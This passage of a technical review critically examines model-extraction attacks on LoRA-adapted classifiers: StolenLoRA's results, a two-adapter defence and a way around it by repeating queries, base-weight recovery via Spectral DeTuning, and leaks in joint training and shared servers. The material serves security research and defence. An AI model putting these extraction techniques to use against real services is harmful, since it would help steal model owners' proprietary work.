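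Refining makes sense for labels taken from prompts, since the generator sometimes draws the wrong bird, but less sense for the victim's answers, which the attacker wants to reproduce. After 20 updates with $\mu=0.9$, the victim's original answer would have only 12% of the weight in the label, and the substitute's own predictions would have the rest. Refining still raised task accuracy by 1 to 3 points in the four settings where Wang and colleagues tested it. They didn't report agreement, so it's unclear whether the substitute also became more like the victim.

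### The experiments

Wang and colleagues trained five victims, each with a rank-4 adapter, from a ViT-Base model pretrained to classify images from ImageNet-21k, a public collection of 14 million images in 21,000 classes. The victims' accuracies were 88.09% on 200 bird species, 94.47% on 256 kinds of object, 85.52% on 67 indoor scenes, 91.07% on 101 foods and 98.66% on 102 flowers.

Each attack had a budget of 10,000 queries, which would cost $12 at Clarifai's 2023 price, and normally received soft labels. On the bird and flower tasks, the attacker could get more labels from the victim than the standard data sets provide for building it. *ALoRE* lists 5,994 labelled images for training and validation in the standard bird collection and 2,040 in the flower collection.

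In the cross-backbone tests, the attacker used a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-1k with masked autoencoding (MAE). MAE hides parts of each image and trains a network to fill them in, so it requires no labels.

The comparison included four earlier attacks. Knockoff Nets, ActiveThief and E3 chose their queries from about 3 million captioned web pictures, and DFME generated its own. Wang and colleagues improved E3 by matching the victim's class names to individual captions, which is more precise than using category names. The table shows relative accuracy.

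| Attack | Birds | Objects | Scenes | Foods | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical backbone** | | | | | |
| Knockoff Nets | 80.54% | 90.71% | 92.59% | 90.62% | 77.28% |
| ActiveThief | 82.11% | 92.01% | 90.57% | 88.22% | 78.56% |
| DFME | 0.64% | 0.51% | 3.17% | 1.78% | 2.85% |
| E3 | 81.67% | 87.18% | 95.22% | 87.46% | 81.77% |
| StolenLoRA-Rand | 85.54% | 92.75% | 96.33% | 86.75% | 95.01% |
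| StolenLoRA-DSL | 83.13% | 94.53% | 96.60% | 88.47% | 88.65% |
| **Cross-backbone** | | | | | |
| Knockoff Nets | 7.69% | 43.76% | 48.87% | 15.89% | 14.35% |
| ActiveThief | 17.50% | 45.40% | 42.14% | 16.59% | 29.49% |
| DFME | 0.58% | 0.53% | 1.56% | 0.98% | 1.48% |
| E3 | 19.92% | 50.99% | 65.31% | 44.56% | 48.94% |
| StolenLoRA-Rand | 51.88% | 54.78% | 69.20% | 47.39% | 60.10% |
| StolenLoRA-DSL | 56.92% | 68.82% | 76.09% | 48.90% | 61.99% |

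In Wang and colleagues' table, the 96.60% success rate is for indoor scenes with the identical backbone, and the best cross-backbone result is 76.09%. This contradicts their abstract, which reports a success rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios". On birds, the best cross-backbone copy classified only 50.14% of test images correctly, compared with 88.09% for the victim.

With the identical backbone, StolenLoRA's advantage is mostly small. Knockoff Nets already reached 77% to 93% relative accuracy using web pictures. StolenLoRA's better version beat the best earlier attack by 1 to 4 points on birds, objects and scenes, but scored 2 points below Knockoff Nets on foods. The gain was large only on flowers, at 13 points. Wang and colleagues' statement that StolenLoRA consistently performs best is therefore wrong for foods.

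StolenLoRA's advantage is much clearer in the cross-backbone setting, where DSL beat E3, the best earlier attack, by 4 to 37 points. Unrelated pictures seem to work well only when the substitute starts with suitable features. Krishna and colleagues had found something similar with text, where random words were much less useful for training a network that had not been pre-trained on how words combine.

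DFME did about as well as guessing, but this is weak evidence about LoRA because DFME had so few queries. With its original settings, DFME uses 1,792 queries per round, so 10,000 queries would have allowed only five full rounds. It had needed millions of queries even on much smaller images.

Whether Rand or DSL works better also depends on the setting. With different backbones, DSL's task accuracy was 1 to 13 points higher than Rand's on all five tasks. With the same backbone, it was less than 2 points higher on three tasks, but 2 points lower on birds and 6 points lower on flowers. DSL also trains on the images it accepts without a query, so some of its gains may come from having more images.

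### When the victim returns only labels

Hard labels reduced the copy's accuracy less here than in some earlier experiments. With the identical backbone, the accuracy of Rand's copy on birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00%. When Atli and colleagues made the same change to Knockoff Nets on 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0%. The top class is probably more informative for a generated picture of a bird than for an unrelated photograph, though the networks also differed.

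Across backbones, hard labels sometimes gave better results. On the 256 kinds of object, they raised Rand's accuracy from 51.75% to 56.69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels may have kept the substitute from fitting the generated images too closely. The rise could also be due to chance, since their tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much results vary between runs. If they vary by 5 points, many of the smaller differences between the attacks are weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

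### Which parts of the attack matter

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the attack on two of the tasks. The table shows task accuracy.

| Version | Birds, identical | Birds, cross | Scenes, identical | Scenes, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand | 75.35% | 45.70% | 82.38% | 59.18% |
| Rand without the template | 72.33% | 42.21% | 80.94% | 54.49% |
| Rand without a language model | 70.66% | 39.20% | 74.70% | 47.09% |
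| Rand with Llama-3.1-8B | 73.96% | 46.74% | 81.04% | 58.43% |
| Rand with GPT-4o | 76.30% | 49.19% | 83.13% | 63.58% |
| DSL | 73.23% | 50.14% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| DSL without label refining | 70.17% | 48.21% | 80.97% | 64.10% |

Prompts written by the language model help most for indoor scenes, where removing the model lowered the score by 8 points with identical backbones and by 12 with different backbones. A plain prompt for a kitchen probably produces similar images each time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, did nearly as well as GPT-4o mini and slightly better on one of the four tests, so the language model doesn't have to be especially capable.

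Without the language model, StolenLoRA lost its advantage over web pictures in three of these four settings. With the identical backbone, it scored 70.66% on birds and 74.70% on scenes, compared with 70.95% and 79.18% for Knockoff Nets. With a different backbone, it trailed E3 on scenes, 47.09% to 55.85%, but stayed well ahead on birds, 39.20% to 17.55%.

Raising DSL's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and raising it further to 0.99 mostly lowered it a little. Wang and colleagues say the drop occurs because a very strict threshold keeps useful images from being queried. But a stricter threshold puts more images into the uncertain pool, from which the attacker chooses the queries, and leaves fewer images that the attacker can use without a query.

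Wang and colleagues attribute StolenLoRA's success largely to how closely its images match the victim's training data. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, where lower scores mean a closer match. On birds, StolenLoRA's images scored 2.14 and those of Knockoff Nets scored 51.44. StolenLoRA had the best score on three tasks, and E3's web pictures did best on objects and scenes. A closer match didn't guarantee a better copy. On foods, Knockoff Nets made the more accurate copy with the identical backbone, even though its images scored 50.04 and StolenLoRA's scored 19.54.

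### What the results say about LoRA

Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA's compactness could make classifiers easier to steal, and conclude that their results reveal a specific vulnerability of LoRA-adapted models. Testing this would have required victim models with the same base model and training data but with every weight fine-tuned. Their tables include no such models, so a high score could come from the shared public base model, the generated images or the small adapter.

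Earlier results don't suggest that LoRA makes a large difference. Against ordinary fine-tuned networks, Knockoff Nets with random pictures reached 96% relative accuracy on the 256 kinds of object, 89% on the birds and 89% on the scenes. Against the LoRA victims with the identical backbone, it reached 91%, 81% and 93%. The original experiments used six times as many queries and different networks and pictures, so this comparison can't settle the question either.

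Much of the victims' accuracy comes from the public base. *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024) reports results for a ViT-Base pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then frozen, with only a new last layer trained on real labelled images. It reached 85.3% accuracy on the same bird dataset and 97.9% on the same flower dataset. The LoRA victims, whose base had slightly different pre-training, were only 2.8 and 0.8 points more accurate, so an attacker who downloads a base this good already has most of what the victim needs to classify the flowers.

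The tables also don't include a substitute trained only on the generated images and their prompt labels, without the victim's answers. This control matters because Shi and colleagues' substitute had gained only about one point on CIFAR-10 from its first 5,000 queries. DSL trains such a substitute in its first step, on ten images per class, but the tables don't give its accuracy. It is therefore unknown how much of the 93.74% accuracy on flowers came from the victim's 10,000 answers.

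*VeilTune* (2026), which studies adapters on language models, includes a control of this kind. It covers methods that let a company fine-tune a model on its own data while the owner keeps the model hidden. In the attack, the company tries to copy the adapter from the values it sees during training. The control is a model that the company trains alone on its own examples. The study measures how often the copy and the control each agree with the hidden model, and the difference between the two scores is a better estimate of what the company gained by copying.

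### What changes when the backbone changes

In the cross-backbone test, the victim's public base model was trained on labelled images from 21,000 classes, while the attacker's was trained without labels on a much smaller collection. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the change of base and the use of a weaker one.

The difference between the two kinds of base is greatest when little of the network can change. *ALoRE* reports that, on about a thousand real flower pictures, a new last layer on the frozen MAE base reached only 19.2%, compared with 97.9% on the ImageNet-21k base. Adding LoRA to the MAE base raised its score to 81.7%. The MAE features contain useful information, but the adapter has to change the network much more to make use of it.

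With enough real data, classifiers built on the MAE base can be considerably more accurate than the stolen copies. Zakarias and Tan (2026), in *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning*, trained LoRA adapters on it using real labelled images and reached 79.8% on birds and 92.8% on flowers, while StolenLoRA's best cross-backbone copies reached 50.14% and 61.16%. On birds, the victim was 8 points more accurate than Zakarias and Tan's classifier, which was 30 points more accurate than the copy. This suggests that the limits of the MAE base explain only a small part of the gap between the victim and the copy.

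The comparison is rough, however, because their adapters had a rank of 64 instead of 4. Wang and colleagues also trained their substitutes for only 20 passes with the same learning rate on both bases, and the MAE base may have needed different settings. A fairer test of an attacker who doesn't know the victim's base would use another model trained on a large labelled collection, which someone copying a bird classifier would have good reason to choose.

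In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a cross-backbone substitute on the victim's own training images. Its outputs were closer to the victim's on test images from the task than on unrelated web pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' different backbones and conclude that an attacker should use images from the victim's task. But models with the same backbone can also diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Krishna and colleagues' question-answering victims differed only in their random seed, and their answers overlapped much less on nonsense than on real questions. A repeat of the test with an identical-backbone substitute would have shown whether the different backbones were responsible.

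### Two adapters in place of one

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that takes advantage of how small the adapters are. The owner trains two, $L_A$ and $L_B$, on the same public base, and the service picks one at random for each query. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(L_A)+\mathcal{L}(L_B)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(L_A\,\|\,L_B),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is each adapter's error on the task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards differences between their outputs. Suppose one adapter gives a picture 90% for sparrow and 10% for finch, and the other gives 60% and 40%. Both choose sparrow, so an honest customer gets the same class either way, but the attacker's substitute receives inconsistent targets.

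The idea resembles the defence in *Protecting DNNs from Theft using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021), which trains several models to disagree on inputs unlike the training data. The two-adapter formula, however, doesn't single out such inputs.

The table shows the copies' task accuracy on birds after 10,000 queries. Wang and colleagues give the reductions for StolenLoRA as percentages, which the table treats as percentage points.

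| Attack | Identical, no defence | Identical, two adapters | Cross, no defence | Cross, two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 70.9% | 20.8% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| StolenLoRA-Rand | 75.4% | 52.4% | 45.7% | 30.1% |
| StolenLoRA-DSL | 73.2% | 63.6% | 50.1% | 35.8% |

The defence worked best against Knockoff Nets, probably because the two adapters disagree more about web pictures than about pictures of birds. It reduced the accuracy of DSL's copy by less than 10 points when the backbones were identical. Wang and colleagues credit this resilience to DSL's choice of queries and its label refining. Refining could well help, since it averages out some of the inconsistency between the adapters. When the backbones differed, though, DSL was only slightly more resilient than Rand, losing 14.3 points compared with 15.6.

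As with MisGUIDE, an attacker could get around the random choice of adapter by sending each image several times. Sending five copies would produce answers from both adapters about 94% of the time and raise the bill for 10,000 images from $12 to $60 at Clarifai's price.

The defence also makes LoRA less convenient, because the owner can no longer merge a single adapter into the public weights and run one ordinary network. The service has to store two merged networks or keep the adapters separate, which makes each answer slower. Honest customers may also get different answers to the same image, and the predicted class could change if the image is borderline.

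## How LoRA extraction differs from copying a whole model

There is little direct evidence that LoRA extraction is much easier than copying a whole model, even though most of the victim's network is public.

### Procedures that start from the weights

Two other procedures separate a LoRA adapter from its base model. Both start from weights that a customer of a prediction service never sees, so neither is LoRA extraction.

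The first is a routine calculation. Anyone who has the adapted model's weights and the public base's weights can subtract one from the other. Suppose a matrix in the base is $W$, and the same matrix is $W'$ after the developer has merged the adapter into it:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\6&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'-W=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

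The difference is the adapter's entire effect on that matrix. The second row of the difference is twice the first, so one column and one row are enough to store it. For larger matrices, a standard method called singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the difference into pieces that can each be stored this way, ordered from largest to smallest. If the adapter has rank 4, the first four pieces add up to the full difference, apart from rounding.

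The second procedure, Spectral DeTuning, recovers a hidden base. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, consider a developer who trains a language model, makes it safer with LoRA and publishes only the safer versions. An attacker who has the weights of several versions can work back to the original:

1. Average the versions' weights to get a first guess at the base.
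2. Subtract the guess from each version, and use SVD to keep only the $r$ largest pieces of the difference. This is an estimate $M_i$ of that version's adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its version, and average the results to get a better guess, $W^*=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (W'_i-M_i)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The method needs no queries or data. From five adapted versions of a vision transformer, Horwitz and colleagues recovered a base model whose internal activations differed from those of the true base by about 0.000001 in cosine distance, compared with 0.1 for an adapted version. They used eight or twelve versions for Mistral-7B, a language model.

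Someone with the weights can also tell whether two models have the same base. If they do, the difference between their weight matrices has rank at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues used this to pick out a model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a group built on version 1.5. A customer who sees only a model's answers can't make this check, and may not know which base the service uses.

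### The two attacks side by side

| | Copying a whole model | LoRA extraction |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | All the weights, and often the architecture | The adapter, usually a new last layer, and sometimes the choice of public base |
| What the attacker starts with | Random weights or any public model | The victim's own public base, or a different one |
| What the answers reveal | How the victim classifies the queries | The same, plus how the victim differs from its base if the two return comparable scores |
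| What the attacker ends up with | A network that behaves like the victim on the task | An adapter and last layer that make a public base behave like the victim on the task |
| Where else the secret can leak | Any copy of the full weights | The adapter file, the merged weights, joint training, and possibly servers that hold many adapters |

The attacker's starting point differs less than the table suggests. Orekondy and colleagues had already used pre-trained substitutes, although Wang and colleagues say that traditional extraction trains a substitute from scratch. In Krishna and colleagues' main attacks on BERT, the attacker even started from the same backbone as the victim, but the victim's owner had fine-tuned every weight instead of training a LoRA adapter.

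### Does a public base make a victim easier to copy?

*Examining the Threat Landscape* compares victims built on seven public networks. Four are ResNets, a convolutional design, pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and three are vision transformers pretrained on 14 million. In the first tests, the owner trained only a new last layer, so the rest of each victim was public. The attacker sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs, received hard labels, and used them to train a new last layer on ViT-L/16, the largest of the transformers.

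On CIFAR-10, the substitute agreed with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.28% of test images and with a ResNet-18 victim on 73.20%. The researchers conclude that victims built on large pre-trained models are more vulnerable to theft.

These two victims differ in too many ways to support that conclusion on their own. ViT-L/16 has 27 times as many weights as ResNet-18, learned from far more photographs, and was also the attacker's own base model. Most importantly, the ViT-L/16 victim classified 97.61% of images correctly and the ResNet-18 victim only 80.74%. A perfect classifier built without copying either victim would agree with them on exactly those shares of images, so agreement would still differ by 17 points. The substitute for the ResNet-18 victim was more accurate than the victim itself, at 82.97%, but reproduced the victim's mistakes poorly.

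The gap on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared when the owner trained all the weights. The ResNet-18 victim's accuracy rose to 96.54%, and agreement rose to 90.89%, compared with 91.06% agreement for a victim built on ViT-B/16, the middle-sized transformer. The researchers didn't test ViT-L/16 this way. A gap of about 12 points remained on indoor scenes and on 256 kinds of object.

Another comparison from the same results is more informative about LoRA. The table shows victims built on the same transformer, first with only the last layer private and then with every weight retrained. The attacker used ViT-L/16 in both cases.

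| Task | Victim's base | Accuracy, last layer only | Agreement, last layer only | Accuracy, all weights | Agreement, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 82.31% | 98.33% | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 91.10% | 98.33% | 91.06% |
| Indoor scenes | ViT-S/16 | 78.51% | 49.70% | 87.01% | 55.97% |
| Indoor scenes | ViT-B/16 | 82.76% | 46.79% | 86.19% | 53.96% |
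| 256 objects | ViT-S/16 | 84.78% | 54.22% | 93.44% | 62.25% |
| 256 objects | ViT-B/16 | 87.67% | 54.72% | 95.14% | 56.98% |

Agreement was lower when only the last layer was private than when the whole network was retrained in five of the six cases, and practically equal in the other. These results don't support the idea that a victim is easier to copy just because fewer of its weights are private. They also don't prove that retraining more weights helps the attacker, because the fully trained victims were more accurate, which tends to raise agreement. None of the victims used LoRA, which changes more than the last layer but much less than the whole network.

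Other results give better evidence that sharing the victim's base helps. Against a ViT-S/16 victim, an attacker who also used ViT-S/16 reached 84.63%, 58.73% and 61.23% agreement on the three tasks, while one who used the much larger ViT-L/16 reached 82.31%, 49.70% and 54.22%. The matching base's advantage of 2 to 9 points is much smaller than the drop in Wang and colleagues' cross-backbone tests, where the attacker's base was weaker as well as different.

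Gecko (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a system for classifying encrypted inputs. The customer runs a public network, encrypts the features it produces, and sends them to a private layer that the owner keeps. Every customer therefore has an exact copy of the public network, but Wei and colleagues found that this gave no advantage in stealing the private layer.

The victim model recognised 101 kinds of object with 95.48% accuracy. The attacker sent it 6,400 ImageNet pictures and received probabilities in return. The substitute reached 85.71% accuracy when the attacker retrained the whole public network, and 83.38% when the attacker froze that network and trained only the layer after it. When the attacker also froze Gecko's method of compressing the features, accuracy fell to 55.81%.

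This shows only that keeping the victim's exact components fixed was no better than adjusting them. The public weights may still be useful to an attacker, because all three substitutes started from pre-trained weights. In a separate CIFAR-10 test that examined the choice of base more directly, attackers who used the victim's public network did no better overall than attackers who used a different one.

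Gecko's private layer is also much larger than a LoRA adapter. Its input is about 100,000 features drawn from all levels of the public network, so with 101 classes it has roughly 10.5 million weights, about 70 times as many as Wang and colleagues' rank-4 adapters. But its size didn't make Gecko hard to copy. Wei and colleagues also built a version whose private layer used a similar number of features, all derived from the end of the public network. With 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of that version were 19 to 27 points more accurate than copies of Gecko. Features from the end of a network already separate many classes well, so the private layer probably had less to add. How much the private part adds to the public network seems to matter more than how many weights it has.

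### What 10,000 answers can determine

No attacker can recover the developer's own matrices $A$ and $B$ from the victim's answers, however many queries the attacker sends. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $R$,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A),$$

so many different pairs produce exactly the same network, as Yao, Liang and colleagues point out in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (2026). In the earlier example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 4) have the same product as the column (2, 4) and the row (1.5, 2).

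This ambiguity doesn't hurt the attacker, because any pair with the right product works equally well. It also barely reduces the number of unknowns. At rank 4, $R$ contains only 16 numbers, so the attacker still has to determine 6,128 of the 6,144 weights in each adapted matrix's pair.

Hard labels don't carry enough information to do that. A label that names one of 200 classes carries at most $\log_2 200$ bits, or about 7.6. The adapters on Wang and colleagues' bird classifier have 147,456 weights. If the developer stores each as a 16-bit number, then

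$$10{,}000\times\log_2 200 \approx 76{,}000 \text{ bits}, \qquad 147{,}456\times 16 \approx 2{,}360{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

The answers can therefore distinguish at most $2^{76{,}000}$ adapters out of $2^{2{,}360{,}000}$, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. The last layer adds 153,800 unknown numbers.

In practice the labels carry much less information than the maximum, because the attacker usually knows what each generated picture is meant to show. If the attacker can predict 90% of the labels, each label carries at most about 1.2 bits on average, so 10,000 labels carry at most about 12,000 bits.

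The same calculation for all 86 million weights of ViT-Base gives about 1.4 billion bits. LoRA makes the unknown part nearly 600 times smaller, but it is still about 30 times too large for 10,000 labels to determine.

The argument applies to arbitrary weights, but trained weights depend on the developer's training data, settings and random seed. Someone who had all three could rebuild the adapter without any queries. The argument also doesn't rule out exact recovery from soft labels. An answer with 200 probabilities of 32 bits each could carry up to about 6,400 bits, so fewer than 400 answers might hold enough information. An attacker would still need a way to solve for the weights, and the exact attacks on deep networks have worked only on much smaller networks.

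LoRA extraction from hard labels copies the victim's behaviour, as whole-model extraction usually does. If the victim classifies birds, for example, the attacker looks for one of the many adapters that would label birds the same way. That adapter may respond quite differently to other images, such as a picture of a kitchen.

### Subtracting the base's answers

A public base gives the attacker one tool that has no counterpart when the whole network is private. The attacker can send the same input to the service and to a local copy of the base, then subtract the base's scores from the victim's:

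$$r(x) = f(x) - f_{\text{base}}(x).$$

If the service added nothing to the base model, the difference between their outputs would be zero for every input. Yao and colleagues tested how much can be learned from these differences about parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the group of methods that includes LoRA. They summarised the differences over many inputs, using measures such as their size, their effect on the order of the classes, and the number of independent patterns they contained. A simple classifier then compared each summary with summaries from models whose adapters the researchers had built.

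Most of the tests used the sentence-pair task MNLI. The method correctly identified which of four types of adaptation was used for 8 of 12 BERT victims, 21 of 24 RoBERTa victims and 12 of 18 DeBERTa victims. It was less reliable on rank, which it only had to place in one of three broad bands. It chose the right band for 8 of 9 BERT victims but only 4 of 9 DeBERTa victims, and the DeBERTa result is consistent with guessing.

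The method was better at recognising a particular version of an adapter. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of services whose adapters had the same task, base model, type and rank, and tested whether the method could tell identical adapters from separately trained ones. With a threshold chosen on other services to catch 95% of true matches, it wrongly matched 10% of the pairs that were different. The final test included only five services. An owner could use such a method to find a service running a stolen adapter file, but it might miss a copy made by extraction, because the thief would have trained that copy separately.

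Knowing the adapter's type didn't save queries. One attacker used some of its queries to work out the type and the rest to train an adapter of that type. A second attacker trained a substitute on all the answers. In all three runs, the first attacker needed 200 queries to reach 80% agreement and the second needed 100. To reach 82%, the first needed 2,000 in every run, while the second needed 100 in one run and 2,000 in the other two.

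The method also has limits that matter for image classifiers. The subtraction works only if the base model and the service return scores for the same classes. Wang and colleagues' victim models had new last layers, so an attacker would have no matching scores to subtract. Yao and colleagues' classifier did not detect new last layers trained along with a LoRA adapter. In all 15 such tests, it assigned at least 80% probability to one of the plain LoRA designs it was trained to recognize.

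The attacker must also be running the right base model. Small differences, such as lower numerical precision or 100 extra training steps, made it only slightly harder to identify adapter types. But Yao and colleagues' test did no better than chance at detecting a mismatched base, so an outsider couldn't tell when the results were unreliable.

### Controls on the output

Yao and colleagues also tested ways for a service to hide its adapter. The table shows how often the attacker still identified the adapter's type and rank band on classification tasks.

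| Control | Type (guessing: 25%) | Rank band (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 41.7% | 77.8% |
| Rounded scores | 41.7% | 77.8% |
| Scores for the top classes only | 41.7% | 77.8% |
| Padding or refactoring the adapter | 41.7% | 77.8% |
| Labels only | 25.0% | 33.3% |

Refactoring was bound to fail because it changes $A$ and $B$ but not their product, so every answer stays the same. Returning only labels reduced both results to chance. The drop in the first column is small, though, because the attacker identified only 41.7% of types from full scores in this test, compared with two-thirds of the BERT victims in the main test.

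It is unclear how much this control reduces usefulness for honest customers. The study gives the loss as 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one table and as zero in another. Yao and colleagues tested only an attacker who compares answers to prepared inputs. An attacker who searched for the victim's decision boundaries might learn more from labels, as Wang did with a distance-measuring method for image classifiers.

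Even where labels hide the adapter's type, they don't prevent extraction, as StolenLoRA's results with hard labels showed.

### What the attacker takes away

A stolen adapter is small and works with software that already runs the public base model. Yao and colleagues compared several copies of one BERT victim model, all made with the same number of queries. MNLI has three classes, so random guessing would be about 33% accurate.

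| Model | Storage | Task accuracy | Agreement | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own adapter | 10.2 MB | 72.2% | 100% | not applicable |
| Adapter of the inferred type | 10.2 MB | 35.6% | 37.7% | 1.00 |
| Adapter of the true type | 10.2 MB | 33.2% | 35.8% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary substitute | 268.5 MB | 33.3% | 33.9% | 0.60 |
| Substitute converted into an adapter | 10.2 MB | 51.7% | 56.3% | 4.46 |

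Only the last copy was clearly better than guessing. The others scored too low to show whether knowing the adapter's type improves a copy. The scores are also hard to reconcile with another MNLI experiment in the same study, where comparable copies agreed with the victim about 80% of the time.

The adapters were 26 to 43 times smaller than the complete substitutes the researchers trained, which makes them easier to store, share and combine with other adapters. They didn't necessarily use less memory to run, since an adapter also needs the whole base model in memory. The converted adapter needed 2,820 MB to run, while complete substitutes needed between 1,539 and 4,105 MB.

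This advantage doesn't depend on whether the victim used LoRA. An attacker can train an adapter on the answers of any classifier, including one whose owner fine-tuned every weight. The size of the stolen file depends on the attacker's method.

### Leaks during joint training

Adapters can leak much more when the attacker helps to train them. In *VeilTune*, the attacker is the company whose data the provider uses to train the adapter, and existing training protocols send that company some of the values computed at each step.

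One protocol sends hidden representations, the lists of numbers that the adapted layers produce for each input. The company knows the public base and its own inputs, so it can fit an adapter $\hat\theta$ that produces the same numbers:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\;\big\|g(X;\hat\theta)-o\big\|^2 .$$

Here $X$ is a batch of inputs, $o$ is what the company received, and $g$ is the same calculation with the company's adapter. Two other protocols send only class scores, and the attack works the same way on them. The company can also slip public sentences into its batches as extra queries.

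The table shows agreement with the provider's final adapter after one training step on 32 examples. The score columns are for the PrivTuner protocol. The control is a local model that the company trained on 16 examples per class.

| Task | Local model | Hidden representations | Class scores | Class scores, 512 extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
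| Business reviews (Yelp) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

On film reviews, the company could reach 90.6% by itself, so the leaked hidden representations added only 8.6 points. The gain was largest on sentence pairs, at about 21 points. Class scores from the 32 examples alone added little on most tasks, and on sentence pairs they produced a copy that was worse than the local model.

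The adapter's small size probably helps this attacker. The provider put rank-4 adapters on two matrices in each of the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large, for a total of 131,072 unknown weights. Film reviews in this set average 17 tokens (words or word fragments). If the company receives 1,024 numbers for each token, 32 reviews give it about 557,000 numbers, more than four for each unknown weight. The whole of RoBERTa-large has roughly 355 million weights, far too many to determine from so few numbers.

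The results with class scores again show that a copy can behave like the adapter without matching its weights. A copy trained on two scores for each of 544 sentences, only 1,088 numbers in total, agreed with the adapter on 97.8% of film reviews.

This attacker has an easier task than an ordinary customer of a prediction service, who doesn't see hidden representations. The RoBERTa classifier also had no secret last layer, because it used the public model's own word predictions to choose a class. The researchers didn't attack a provider who was fine-tuning the whole network, so they didn't measure how much of the leak is due to LoRA. Their proposed protocol prevents the leak by hiding every value that depends on the adapter from the company throughout training.

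### Adapter files and shared servers

A leaked adapter file would be more useful to a thief than any number of the model's answers to queries, because it contains the exact weights. Leaked merged weights would be almost as useful, because the thief could subtract the public base model's weights to recover the adapter's update.

Small adapters also make it practical to serve many customers from one machine. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of 62 papers on language models, describes S-LoRA, a system that keeps all its adapters in the server's main memory. S-LoRA loads the adapters in use into a pool that also holds temporary data from customers' requests. One machine may therefore hold many owners' secrets, but this alone doesn't let a customer read them.

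Researchers have also found leaks between customers on shared servers, but these leaks expose prompts rather than adapter weights. Some servers save time by reusing work when two prompts begin with the same text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes how an attacker can time the first part of a response to find out whether a prompt shares its beginning with one already stored. The timing signal is stronger when the shared text is longer, and it can almost vanish on faster hardware.

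Running an adapter in an isolated part of the processor is one way to protect it, but this can't stop LoRA extraction because customers still receive the answers. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) runs each base model and private adapter in its own isolated environment. Serving several adapters together would require separate encryption keys and separate temporary storage for each customer. The hardware can prove which software it is running, but that doesn't rule out leaks through timing or patterns of memory use. Protection is also slow on an ordinary processor, where a model with 8 billion weights took 11.1 seconds per request, compared with 0.4 seconds on a graphics processor with its own security features.

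### Which differences researchers have measured

The best-supported difference is that the attacker can compare the victim with its base model. Full scores can reveal an adapter's type or version, and with hidden representations from joint training, the attacker can make a nearly perfect copy. Both results come from language models, and the first used small samples. It is less certain how much the attacker gains by using the same base as the victim. The benefit was large in Wang and colleagues' tests, modest in *Examining the Threat Landscape* and absent in *Gecko*.

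Identical-backbone attacks also assume that the attacker knows which base the victim uses. An attacker who doesn't know may be able to get around this by training a substitute on each of several public bases, using the same set of the victim's answers, and keeping the one that best predicts answers held back for testing. This would take more computing time but no extra queries.

It is still an assumption that LoRA makes a classifier easier to steal or reduces the number of queries needed to steal it. Neither these studies nor Wang and colleagues' experiments compared attacks on matched LoRA and fully fine-tuned victims.
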